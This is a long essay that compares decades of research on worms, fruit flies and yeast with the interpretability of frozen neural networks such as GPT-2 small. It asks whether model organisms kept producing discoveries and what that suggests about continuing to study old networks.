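The findings seem to have come in bursts rather than in steady decline. The clearest burst was in wiring diagrams, several of which appeared within ten years of each other after the long gap. Studies of behaviour had no such gap, but they also produced new kinds of findings after researchers began using calcium imaging and controlling neurons with light. Faumont, Lindsay and Lockery, for instance, credit imaging and microfluidics with the first explanations of how worms choose between alternatives.

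It is harder to tell whether discoveries per researcher have fallen. One laboratory produced the map and the touch circuit, while Emmons counted over 1,000 worm laboratories by 2015. Many of those don't study the nervous system, so dividing discoveries by laboratories would be misleading. Still, none of the later findings above explains a behaviour as completely as the touch circuit, which runs from the skin to the muscles, so the easiest circuit probably did come first.

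There is clearly more to learn about the worm, since more than half of its interneuron classes are still largely unexplained. Research has also moved from single neurons towards combinations of neurons, as one would expect if much of what is still unknown is how the parts interact. Emmons, for example, recommends killing certain neurons in pairs, because when two neurons have nearly the same connections, either may be able to make up for the loss of the other.

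New instruments do not fully explain why studying the worm has continued to produce findings. The forgetting experiment relied on imaging to locate the change in AWA, but it began with a new test of what worms remember and a search for mutants, a method Brenner had used since the 1960s. Sasakura and colleagues describe another simple test, in which a worm has to cross a barrier of toxic copper to reach an attractive smell. Researchers used it to find an interneuron that weighs the two signals against each other. Better behavioural tests could probably have revealed some of these functions decades earlier, much as counting GPT-2's mistakes separately could have exposed the gaps in its best-known circuit in 2022.

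## Attempts to predict worm activity and behaviour from the wiring diagram

The worm's behaviour and neural activity are hard to predict from the wiring diagram alone, because the diagram omits most of what determines how one neuron affects another.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

A hypothetical worm has only two neurons. The first is active when the smell of food is getting stronger, and it connects to the second, which makes the worm turn. The wiring diagram is the same whether this connection excites or inhibits the second neuron, but the worm's behaviour is different. If the worm normally turns twice a minute, an excitatory connection might raise this to three times a minute when the smell is getting stronger. The worm would then keep interrupting its approach and tend to drift away from the food. An inhibitory connection might lower the rate to once a minute, so the worm would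 travel further whenever it was heading the right way and gradually reach the food.

Researchers usually guess a connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron) from the chemical the sending neuron releases. The simulation *Neural Interactome*, for example, treats neurons that release GABA as inhibitory and those that release glutamate or acetylcholine as excitatory. This rule can fail because the effect also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors.

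Researchers also have to guess the strength of each connection. *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* describes the common method of adding up the sizes of the synapses between two cells and assuming that larger synapses are stronger. But Varshney and colleagues point out that nobody knows how strong a gap junction is relative to a chemical synapse.

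The wiring diagram alone can't show how the worm's neurons respond to a stimulus, so a model must also specify how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most of the worm's neurons seem to respond with gradual changes in voltage rather than the sharp spikes of standard neuron models. *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations* (Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz, 2013) therefore combined the wiring with a neuron model in which voltage changes gradually.

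The same worm may respond differently at different times. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that a worm can learn within a minute, so a map of neural responses averaged over many trials will miss some of the changes that matter for behaviour.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

The most direct way to find out how neurons affect each other is to activate one and record the rest. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this throughout the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They gave worms a light-sensitive protein to activate the neurons, a calcium indicator to show their activity and coloured markers to identify them. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a light pulse of up to half a second at a single neuron and recorded the others.

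The recordings came from 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (about 6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. In many other pairs, the second neuron seemed to respond sometimes, but the pair passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence. About 11% of the reliable effects were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

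As expected, neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs met the criterion for having no effect. A missing response doesn't prove that a synapse does nothing, since the synapse may work only when the animal is in certain states.

A signal can also travel through several neurons, so Randi and colleagues couldn't just compare each response with the number of synapses between the two cells. They built a model that followed signals along every path, using connection strengths from the wiring diagram, signs estimated from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing. The model identified pairs of neurons that were more likely to have large responses.

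The model predicted the size of the responses very poorly. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the average response for every pair. The model's R² was below 0, even after the researchers rescaled its predictions to fit the measurements as closely as possible.

They next fitted the signs and strengths of the model's connections to the measurements, without adding new connections. Agreement improved but remained poor. Wrong guesses about signs and strengths therefore explained only part of the mismatch, although the model's simplified neurons may also have contributed.

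Predicting spontaneous activity was a better test of the atlas. Randi and colleagues recorded immobilised worms without stimulating them and measured which neurons tended to be active together. Synapse counts predicted this badly, and the anatomical model did somewhat better. Predictions from the measured responses were best, especially when the researchers simulated input to a particular set of six neurons. They chose that set because it worked well, which may exaggerate the result, but they also looked for the best set for the anatomical model.

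The atlas may not describe normal worms very accurately. The worms were immobilised during the recordings, and the added genes had slowed them to an average of 0.02 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Activating one neuron at a time also can't reveal effects that require two neurons to be active together.

### Signals outside the synapses

Some of the mismatch between the worms' responses and the wiring diagram came from neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to neurons with no synapse from the cell that released them. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better than normal worms' responses did, though still not well.

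The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, and the anatomical model predicted that three types of sensory neuron would not respond to it. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces, and they responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Measurements across the head revealed 53 pairs of neurons that probably communicate only outside synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second, so peptides can do more than slowly change a worm's behavioural state.

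Peptides can reverse the predicted sign of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases a peptide.

Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, had already mapped some of these signals. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a much larger map. They started from laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors and kept 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes whose products react at low concentrations. They used gene-expression data to identify which neurons make each peptide and which have its receptor. They then drew a connection wherever a peptide could plausibly travel from a neuron that makes it to one that has its receptor.

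Even when limited to short-range signals, the map of peptide signalling between the worm's neurons contains 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic wiring. Only about 5% of the pairs connected on the peptide map also have a chemical synapse. The map also connects the CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses, to much of the nervous system.

Researchers inferred these connections from genes and anatomy, without observing the signals. The map includes only 51 of roughly 150 known or suspected peptide receptors. It connects a third of all pairs of neurons, so it rules out few possibilities and probably adds little predictive power by itself. It is more useful for explaining an effect like RID's after someone has measured it.

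### Recordings from moving worms

Recordings from immobilised worms can't show how neurons work together during normal behaviour. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded activity across the brains of moving worms and fitted a model of how each neuron's activity related to the worm's behaviour. They then mapped the results onto the wiring diagram.

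The relationship between some neurons' activity and behaviour changed with the worm's state, so a single label such as "active during reversals" would be incomplete for them. This model describes neural activity given the behaviour, so it doesn't show that either can be predicted from the wiring.

### Many models that fit one behaviour

Before these measurements existed, modellers had to search for plausible values for everything the wiring diagram leaves out. Izquierdo and Beer did this in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (2013) for klinotaxis, in which a worm steers towards salt by comparing concentrations as its head swings from side to side.

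Izquierdo and Beer looked for paths from two salt-sensing neurons to four motor neurons in the neck. Paths of any length would have involved 88% of the worm's neurons. They kept only paths with three steps and at least two contacts at each step, which left a circuit of ten neurons.

A program then searched for 20 unknown values, including the signs and strengths of the connections. It started with random sets of values, tested how well a simulated worm approached the salt with each set, and repeatedly varied the most successful ones. Izquierdo and Beer ran the search 100 times. They kept the 27 best results, which scored at least 0.75 on a scale where 0 means getting no closer on average and 1 would mean being at the saltiest point throughout.

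The model worms did equally well in a salt gradient of a different shape. They also turned more or less sharply depending on their direction, much as real worms do, although the program had rewarded them only for getting close to the salt. This is modest evidence that the circuit is realistic, but the side-to-side movement was built into the model, and the comparison with real worms was only qualitative.

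The 27 successful models had very different parameter values, partly because the signs of synapses (whether they excite or inhibit) can compensate for each other. A signal from a sensory neuron crosses three chemical synapses on its way to a motor neuron, so there are eight possible combinations of signs. Reversing any two signs leaves the overall effect unchanged, so even if researchers knew that effect, four combinations would remain possible.

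The models made different predictions about experiments that nobody had yet done. Removing either of two neurons called AIZ impaired all 27 models, while some still worked without one of the two AIY neurons. Izquierdo and Beer therefore proposed killing these neurons individually in real worms, since earlier experiments had killed them in pairs. Researchers have similarly found several circuits in GPT-2 small that fit one behaviour, but those circuits are competing descriptions of known weights, whereas the worm's weights were unknown.

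### Models fitted to neural recordings

Fitting a model to recordings as well as behaviour should eliminate many of these alternatives. In *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) fitted a simulation of the worm's nervous system to calcium recordings. They withheld some neurons' activity and had the model predict it from the rest. The model did significantly better with the real wiring than without it, so the diagram contains useful information about activity when combined with recordings.

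Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted a simpler model to recordings from worms whose neurons had been stimulated with light, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. Its equations are linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect, and they include random noise. The model takes the list of possible connections from the diagram but learns their strengths from the recordings. This separates the question of whether the diagram lists the right connections from the question of whether anyone can read their strengths from a micrograph.

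A theoretical study by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar suggests why recordings help so much. They trained one artificial network to imitate another that had the same connection weights but different neuron properties. Sharing the weights often did little to make the two behave alike. But training the first network to match recordings from a small subset of the second's neurons could be enough to make it match the rest too.

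*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates part of the worm's nervous system, the neurons that control forward and backward movement. It takes their connections from the wiring diagram and other values from brain-wide imaging and electrical recordings. When it receives realistic input from over a hundred other neurons, the model switches between forward movement and reversal at apparently random times, as real worms do.

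Its published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, also stimulates the model's neurons one at a time and compares the responses with Randi and colleagues' atlas. This is a harder test than matching the general pattern of movement, because a model can produce realistic switching through the wrong mechanism. But the simulation depends on input that researchers supply, so it doesn't predict a worm's next reversal from its wiring.

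### Simulating the whole animal

A complete model would also need a body and an environment, since each movement changes what the worm senses next. OpenWorm, an open-source project, has been working towards such a simulation for more than a decade. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, joined detailed model neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, and its worm zigzagged towards food much as a real one does. Its developers built it from both the wiring diagram and recorded neural activity. Work on joining neural and body models continues, for example in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025).

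Lifelike movement is fairly weak evidence that the simulated neurons work like real ones. Izquierdo and Beer's 27 models all reached the salt, and a detailed simulation has many more adjustable values than the 20 in theirs. Correctly predicting the effect of killing a neuron would be better evidence, provided nobody had used that result to build the model.

Some simulations avoid fitting. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) simulated 279 neurons using the wiring diagram and standard values from earlier work. They applied a constant current to one neuron at a time, at five strengths, and the network began to oscillate in 163 cases. They then sorted the neurons into six groups with similar responses.

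In about 70% of the sorting runs, 22 of the 24 neurons in the circuit for forward movement and 23 of the 31 in the circuit for backward movement fell into the same group. In the other runs, the two circuits mostly fell into separate groups. Neurons that sense chemicals were spread across all six groups. The main pattern held when Sar and colleagues used different estimates of the synapses' signs.

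The groups of neurons that Sar and colleagues found in their simulation differed from those other researchers had derived from the measured atlas. The two sets can't be compared directly, because the atlas covers only the head and includes some neurons that the simulation left out. The simulation also omits neuropeptides. Gap junctions largely determined its groups, partly because in its equations neurons joined by gap junctions pull each other's voltages together. Sar and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses for experiments, which seems right because the model has not yet correctly predicted the result of a new experiment.

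### Access to a worm and to a frozen network

Most of the missing information in these studies is available for a neural network as soon as someone downloads it.

| What researchers need | In the worm | In a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and strength of each connection | Estimated from genes and synapse size, or fitted to recordings | Stored exactly in the weights |
| How each unit responds to its inputs | Measured for some neurons, assumed for others | Specified in the code |
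| Signals outside the wiring | Neuropeptides and other chemicals | None |
| Activity of every unit | Indirect and noisy, through calcium | Available exactly |
| Identical copies | Wiring and past experience vary | Available, if the software matches |
| Repeating an experiment | The animal may have changed | The same input gives the same result |

A signal atlas would be much easier to make for GPT-2 small than for the worm. Each of the model's 144 attention heads can directly or indirectly affect any head in a later layer, which gives 9,504 pairs. For a given text, a researcher could measure every pair by running the model once normally and once with each head removed. An ordinary computer could finish these 145 runs within minutes. The researcher would not need to let an animal recover between measurements or consider whether the measurement had changed its behaviour.

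However, that atlas would be exact for only one text. Another text might activate different heads and change which ones affect each other, much as a worm's state changes the effects of its neurons. The network is easier to study because researchers know the text and can reuse it, whereas they can only partly observe a worm's state. But they still have to find a rule that covers texts they haven't tried.

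A perfect simulation of the worm would let biologists predict its response to any stimulus, but they would still have to work out what its interneurons do. Researchers have been in the same position with GPT-2 small since 2019. Both systems have units that do several jobs and units that take over when others fail, which makes it hard to tell what each unit does.

The worm is therefore a good guide to only some kinds of long-term yield. Worm biologists spent decades measuring the signs of connections, discovering signals between unconnected neurons and finding ways to record activity, and none of this work has a counterpart in a frozen network. The slow work of finding out what each interneuron contributes to behaviour is a better comparison. Even with perfect access, a network may not be quicker to understand, because GPT-2 small has over 100 times as many neurons as the worm and a much wider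 range of behaviour.

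## Why fruit flies, yeast and worms kept yielding discoveries for a century

In 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan, a zoologist at Columbia University, found a male fruit fly with white eyes instead of the usual red. When he bred it, white eyes appeared in males, in the ratios Mendel's rules predict for a single hereditary factor. The result persuaded Morgan that such factors, or genes, are located on particular chromosomes.

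Biologists have studied the same species, *Drosophila melanogaster*, ever since. The table lists the four Nobel Prizes for fly research described in *The secret lives of Drosophila flies*, a fifth from 2017, and four for research on the worm *C. elegans*.

| Year | Animal | Laureates | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Fly | Morgan | The role of chromosomes in heredity |
| 1946 | Fly | Muller | X-rays cause mutations |
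| 1995 | Fly | Lewis, Nüsslein-Volhard, Wieschaus | Genes that control the early embryo |
| 2002 | Worm | Brenner, Horvitz, Sulston | Genes that control organ development and cell death |
| 2006 | Worm | Fire, Mello | RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA silences matching genes |
| 2008 | Worm | Chalfie, with two others | A fluorescent protein that makes chosen cells glow |
| 2011 | Fly | Hoffmann, with two others | How the innate immune system switches on |
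| 2017 | Fly | Hall, Rosbash, Young | Genes behind daily rhythms |
| 2024 | Worm | Ambros, Ruvkun | MicroRNA, short RNA that regulates genes |

Yeast has a similar record, which includes the 2001 prize for the genes that control cell division.

### What the prizes can show

The list is good evidence that some important discoveries came late. It provides almost no information about yield per researcher, because each prize goes to at most three people, however many laboratories work on the animal. Prizes also come long after the work. The 2024 prize was for papers published in 1993, so the list would look the same if important discoveries about the worm had stopped in 2010.

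It is also hard to credit a prize to one species. Emmons counted eight laureates for the first three prizes involving the worm, but two of them were chemists who shared the 2008 prize for work on the fluorescent protein itself, which comes from a jellyfish.

The biggest problem with generalizing from fruit flies, yeast and worms is that they were chosen as examples because they succeeded. Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, names several animals that biologists tried as standard laboratory species and gave up on. Julian Huxley hoped that the shrimp *Gammarus* would become a British equivalent of the fruit fly, and Morgan's American opponents had similar hopes for a flatworm. The century of fly research shows how long a species can remain productive, but the typical species probably does much worse.

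### Experiments that produce their own material

Kohler says that Morgan first used the fly to test whether intense selection would push a species into a period of rapid mutation. The usual story, which *Developmental genetics with model organisms* repeats, is that he chose it to study heredity because it breeds quickly in a milk bottle. Selection didn't cause rapid mutation, but the experiment required huge numbers of flies. Visible mutations occur in perhaps a few flies per 100,000, so Morgan began to see them when his experiments became large enough. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies too, but he counted only pupae to save time and missed the chance to find mutants among the adults.

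In 1912 two of Morgan's students, Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, began mapping the fly's genes. Genes on the same chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, but paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments, a process called crossing over. The farther apart two genes are, the more often a swap separates them, so the distance between them can be worked out from how often they separate.

Suppose that crossing over separates two genes in 1% of offspring. Among 1,000 flies, researchers would expect 10 such cases, give or take about three, so their estimate of the distance between the genes would have an error of about 30%. With 100,000 flies, the error would fall to about 3%. They would also probably find a few new mutants among those flies, and mapping each one would take more crosses and more flies.

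Kohler compares this to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Morgan's earlier system had sorted mutants by organ and described each with a formula. He had to keep revising the formulas as new mutants appeared, whereas new mutants only made a map fuller. In 1911 Morgan wrote to a colleague that he should have "prepared for a large campaign".

Later researchers no longer had to wait for mutations to appear. *Living collections* describes how they began causing mutations with X-rays in the 1920s and with chemicals in the 1960s. In the 1970s they began building collections of thousands of fly stocks, each with a different gene insertion, and in the 1980s they added new genetic engineering techniques. These methods, along with collecting strains from the wild, have given researchers hundreds of thousands of distinct kinds of fly.

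Kohler's account explains very well why fly researchers never ran out of work, but less well why that work stayed important, because researchers may learn much less from mapping the thousandth gene than the tenth. Many biologists at the time thought Morgan's group had given up questions about embryos and evolution to collect plentiful data on chromosomes.

### Shared stocks and databases

Morgan's group sent mutant flies free to any qualified researcher who asked. Recipients had to say what they planned to do with the flies and share their own stocks in return. When the geneticist Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a research problem that both had started on, Sturtevant refused, because nobody owned a problem. Morgan suspected this generosity came easily because there were enough flies for everyone. Kohler agrees, and contrasts this openness with the secrecy of searches for vitamins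 and hormones, where only the first to succeed gets the reward.

The flies also had to be comparable. Wild flies carry so many hidden mutations that early crosses rarely gave the expected ratios, and flies from different places gave different results. Bridges spent about a decade assembling standard stocks from the chromosomes of many flies. Geneticists elsewhere could use these stocks to repeat the Columbia experiments and build on them.

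*Model Organisms* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2020) extends this explanation to modern biology, arguing that a model organism depends on stock centres, databases, conferences and long-term funding as much as on how convenient it is to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Model Organisms* (2026) applies the argument to the axolotl, a salamander that many biologists have used but that lacks some of this support. *Re-thinking organisms* (Leonelli and Ankeny, 2012) examined four databases such as FlyBase and found that they also influence what researchers do with old results.

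Shared resources such as stock centres and databases make the next experiment cheaper, which works against diminishing returns. But an organism's success also attracts money for these resources, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the discoveries made in fruit flies. Nobody has compared two equally promising species when only one received such support.

### New instruments and new questions

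One of the most useful fly tools is the GAL4/UAS system, which *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry* describes. Researchers breed one line of flies that makes a yeast protein, GAL4, only in a chosen tissue, and another line in which GAL4 switches on a chosen gene. When they cross the two lines, the offspring have that gene switched on only in that tissue. With 1,000 lines of each kind, researchers could make a million combinations without engineering another fly.

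Some of the tools fly researchers use came from work on other species. RNA interference, discovered in the worm, let them build libraries of fly stocks for silencing genes one at a time. Bilder and Irvine (2017), in *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem*, argue that such innovations keep fly research from becoming obsolete. Both are fly researchers arguing for support of their field, but the Nobel Prizes awarded for fly research in 2011 and 2017 suggest that they may be right.

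Researchers also asked new questions about mutants they already had. Morgan's group kept a mutant called bithorax, which has an extra winglike structure on each side, and at first its gene was one more to map. Cossins recounts in *Lords of the Fly, circa 1910* that the mutant later helped Edward Lewis, one of Sturtevant's students, discover the Hox genes, which control how the embryos of many kinds of animal form the right parts in the right places.

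The historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, observed that a model organism can remain in use after whole research programmes have ended. Gene mapping by crosses might have reached diminishing returns while the fly became more useful for studying immunity or sleep. A single curve of returns from fly research would hide this, because it would combine several programmes at different stages.

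### From odd worms to human genes

The worm is transparent, so John Sulston could watch its cells divide under a microscope. By the early 1980s he, Robert Horvitz and Judith Kimble had traced every cell from the egg to the adult. The same cells die at the same points in every normal worm, so biologists could recognise mutants in which those cells survive. Horvitz and others used such mutants to find genes that control cell death, and Ankeny and Leonelli describe how biologists then found corresponding genes in humans. The literature on cell death that later overwhelmed Lazebnik grew partly from this work.

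Biologists took longer to see that microRNA was important. Each stage of a worm's growth has its own pattern of cell divisions. Worms without a working *lin-4* gene repeat early patterns and never develop the opening for laying eggs. Worms without a working *lin-14* gene do roughly the opposite and skip early patterns. This suggested that *lin-4* normally reduces *lin-14*'s activity. Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun, who had both worked on these mutants in Horvitz's laboratory, tried to find out how.

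In 1993 Ambros and his colleagues reported that *lin-4* produces a piece of RNA about 22 units long instead of coding for a protein. Ruvkun's group found that the messenger RNA of *lin-14*, the copy of the gene that cells use to make its protein, has several stretches that partly match this short RNA. The two laboratories concluded that the short RNA binds to those stretches and reduces the amount of protein.

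For seven years this seemed peculiar to worms. In 2000, Ruvkun's group described a second short RNA, *let-7*, and found it in many other animals, including flies and humans. Other laboratories soon searched directly for short RNAs and found dozens more. Biologists now know of hundreds of these microRNAs in humans, and a single one can regulate many genes.

This history is hard to reconcile with the simplest sampling model, which predicts that late findings will be narrow. Biologists had been studying the worm for about 30 years when two groups found a mechanism that operates throughout the animal kingdom. The history also shows the limits of studying one species. Researchers could not have learned how common microRNAs are from *lin-4* in the worm alone, so they had to look in other animals.

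Biologists have good reason to expect such matches, because all these animals descend from a common ancestor. The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie treat a laboratory animal as a specimen of a larger group, and say researchers generalise from it using what they know about its relatives. Ankeny and Leonelli think ancestry alone is not enough and put more weight on the research practices that connect one species to another. Both views fit the microRNA case, because ancestry made it likely that humans would share the mechanism, but researchers still had to compare the sequences.

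### How much is still unknown

Even the smallest organisms have many unexplained parts. In 2016 a team led by the geneticist Craig Venter produced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with only 473 genes. The team had removed nearly every gene that its parent bacterium could lose without dying or growing much more slowly. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that 149 of the remaining genes had no specific known function when the team published its results. For 79 of those, researchers couldn't identify even a broad category of function.

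That number has since fallen. According to *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism*, computer methods suggested functions for 66 of the 149, including 24 that may move substances across the cell's membrane. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026) puts the unexplained share at about 15%, roughly half the original figure, and proposes functions for about a quarter of the proteins in that group. The real improvement may be smaller, because the two counts may use different standards and computer predictions are not experimental tests.

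Yeast has far more genes, and thousands of researchers have studied it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Wood, Lock and colleagues, 2019) counted a protein as known if database curators had linked it to at least one informative process, such as DNA replication. Even by this lenient standard, 676 proteins in fission yeast (13%) and 978 in baker's yeast (17%) had unknown roles. The share of known proteins had risen by only four or five percentage points in a decade.

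The count for fission yeast had fallen to 616 by December 2025, according to *PomBase in 2026*, an update on the species' main database. That is a net fall of 60 in about seven years. At that pace, clearing the list would take more than 70 years, though small differences in method make this a rough estimate.

Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*, searched about 100,000 publications for the names of baker's yeast genes and divided each publication among the genes it mentioned. They found that 235 genes, less than 4% of the total, accounted for about 45% of the literature, while 4,120 genes shared about 12%.

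In the late 1990s, about 300 genes a year appeared in the literature for the first time, compared with about 30 now. Some of this decline was inevitable, because only 640 of the 6,691 genes have never appeared. But more than 2,000 genes still have less than the equivalent of one full publication, and the number reaching that threshold each year has also fallen, to about the level of the late 1980s. Publications on well-studied genes have continued to increase.

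Tantoso and colleagues estimate that explaining the remaining yeast genes will take about another 50 years, but such forecasts deserve some suspicion. In 2007, Lourdes Peña-Castillo and Timothy Hughes predicted a nearly complete list of gene functions by about 2020, but the main yeast database still had 932 genes of unknown function in 2023.

These genes may be unexplained because they are difficult or because few people study them. Wood and colleagues give evidence of both. Researchers normally grow yeast in comfortable conditions, where many genes seem to do nothing. Only 34% of baker's yeast mutants lacking one gene grow abnormally in those conditions, but 97% of genes matter for growth in at least one of the many stressful environments researchers have tried. Funders and reviewers also tend to prefer proteins already known to be important.

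In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether neglected genes matter. They built the Unknome database, which ranks proteins by how little researchers know about them, and chose 260 little-known genes that flies share with humans. They then used RNA interference to reduce the activity of each gene in flies. For some genes, this killed the flies. Tests on the surviving flies linked other genes to fertility, development, movement, disposal of faulty proteins and resistance to stress.

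*A machine learning classifier to identify and prioritise genes* (2026) describes most of the poorly understood genes in this screen as having identifiable functions. A first clue to a gene's function doesn't explain how the gene works, but the screen shows that existing tools could have been used to study these genes. RNA interference was by then an old method, so biologists could have learned much of this years earlier.

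### Critics of model organisms

Some biologists think that concentrating on a few species has harmed biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jessica Bolker and Farris (2020) among critics who say that researchers have too readily assumed that molecular processes are the same everywhere and have neglected differences between species. Bolker also warns that laboratory life changes animals in ways researchers may not recognise. A standardised animal makes experiments easier to repeat but may represent wild animals or human patients less well. Some medical researchers now expose laboratory mice to more microbes for this reason.

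The evidence that model organisms have crowded out other species is mixed. Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014), in *Publication Trends in Model Organism Research*, found that the share of papers on other species in the journal *Genetics* had fallen sharply since 1960, although the diversity of species had not. By 2010, other species accounted for a quarter of the papers but three quarters of the diversity. Publications on a species didn't necessarily increase after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, officially recognized it as a model organism.

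In a broader sample of 817,239 publications, Peirson and colleagues (2017) found that the use of model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. Funding may still favour them. An NIH study reported in 2016 found that applications to work on model organisms succeeded more often than NIH applications overall, though better proposals could explain some of the difference.

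The critics' case is therefore stronger for particular fields than for biology as a whole. Their argument also makes it harder to draw a simple lesson from the prizes, because the fly and the worm received decades of funding and attention, and nobody knows what the same effort would have found in other animals.

### What a frozen network shares with a species

A species changes much more than a saved network does. Flies mutate, develop from eggs and produce offspring with new combinations of genes. Saved weights don't change on their own, but researchers can change copies of them.

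Ablating part of a network resembles deleting a gene but is far easier. Fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new examples, is closer to breeding a new strain. Retraining the same design from a new random seed is more like running evolution again, which fly researchers cannot do.

Even so, a network has no close equivalent of Kohler's breeder reactor. Fly mutants were valuable partly because each one revealed an unknown gene, whereas a network's weights are all listed from the start. Ablation can show what a known component does, but it doesn't reveal new components. Features are more like undiscovered genes, because researchers have to find them. But the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its settings, so researchers have no agreed map on which to place each new one.

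Researchers can cross two networks by moving a component from one to the other if both are fine-tuned copies of the same network, because their weights still correspond one to one. Networks trained from different seeds don't have this correspondence.

Networks share most of the other advantages, and some are easier to maintain. Anyone can copy a network's weights exactly, while a fly stock centre has to keep its animals alive and breeding. Researchers can use new instruments on old networks, as they did on InceptionV1. They can also test a network on unusual inputs, much as yeast researchers use stressful conditions to expose a gene's role. An old network leaves less room for new questions, because GPT-2 small, for example, can't do many of the things people now want to understand in language models.

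Conservation across species is the advantage that networks most clearly lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for researchers who use neural networks as stand-ins for animals, since animals and networks share no evolutionary history. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor either. They share a mechanism only when similar data and designs have led training to similar solutions, so researchers have to check for it in each case. Fine-tuned models are an exception because they start from a parent model's weights.

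If biologists had only been allowed to delete genes from one existing strain, they could have done some of the prizewinning work but not all of it. Morgan and his students could not have mapped chromosomes without crosses, and Chalfie could not have added a jellyfish gene to a worm. But much of the work on embryos, cell death and microRNA began with animals in which a gene had stopped working, and ablation allows the same kind of experiment on a frozen network. Biologists still had to look beyond the worm to learn that microRNAs also exist in humans.

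## Which models researchers choose to study, and why

Biologists kept studying flies and worms partly because so many others already did. Researchers who study neural networks have similar reasons to stay with an old model, but they move to new ones, which come out every few months. The number of papers about an old network therefore depends on which networks researchers choose to study, as well as on how much is left to find.

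### Counts of model use

There is no good year-by-year count of which models interpretability papers use. The best partial count is in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about grammar, published up to July 2025, and recorded 3,074 separate results. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, accounted for 30% of the results. The four most studied models, which include BERT and GPT-2, accounted for 62%. One paper can contribute many results, so these shares don't show how many researchers used each model.

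The number of papers on grammar peaked in 2022 and then fell. Part of the fall may be due to criticism of a common method rather than researchers running out of findings. Many of these papers used probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. In 2022 Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing, pointing out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The number of probing studies on BERT and similar models fell from 27 that year to 11 the next.

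Graichen and colleagues suggest that awareness of the method's limits contributed to the decline. They may be right, but ChatGPT also appeared at the end of 2022, and researchers were already moving from models like BERT to models that predict the next word. The count doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Download figures are even harder to interpret. The *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, where most developers share open models, showed 10,125,941 downloads in a month. The *pythia-160m* page from Mixpeek, a software vendor, gives about 2.3 million a month for Pythia-160M. But EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, one of the extra training runs that hardly anyone except a researcher would want, had only 21,831. So most downloads of the popular models probably come from courses, software tests and programs that fetch the model again each time they run. Each figure also covers only a single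 month, so they show no trend.

### How old a model is when researchers study it

Researchers testing what AI systems can do usually choose fairly recent models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old, though the sample was hand-picked and may not be typical. *Frontier Lag* (2026) covers over 12,000 papers and measures the lag in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The result depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have been run. The median lag was 14.84 points if they were run on the day of publication, 10.45 if they were run 180 days earlier, and 3.83 if they were run a year earlier.

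The best-known interpretability studies came years after the models they examined were released. GPT-2 was more than three years old when Wang and colleagues published its circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in November 2022, and InceptionV1 was over five years old when the Circuits thread began. A lack of studies in a model's first year or two is therefore weak evidence about how much researchers will eventually learn from it.

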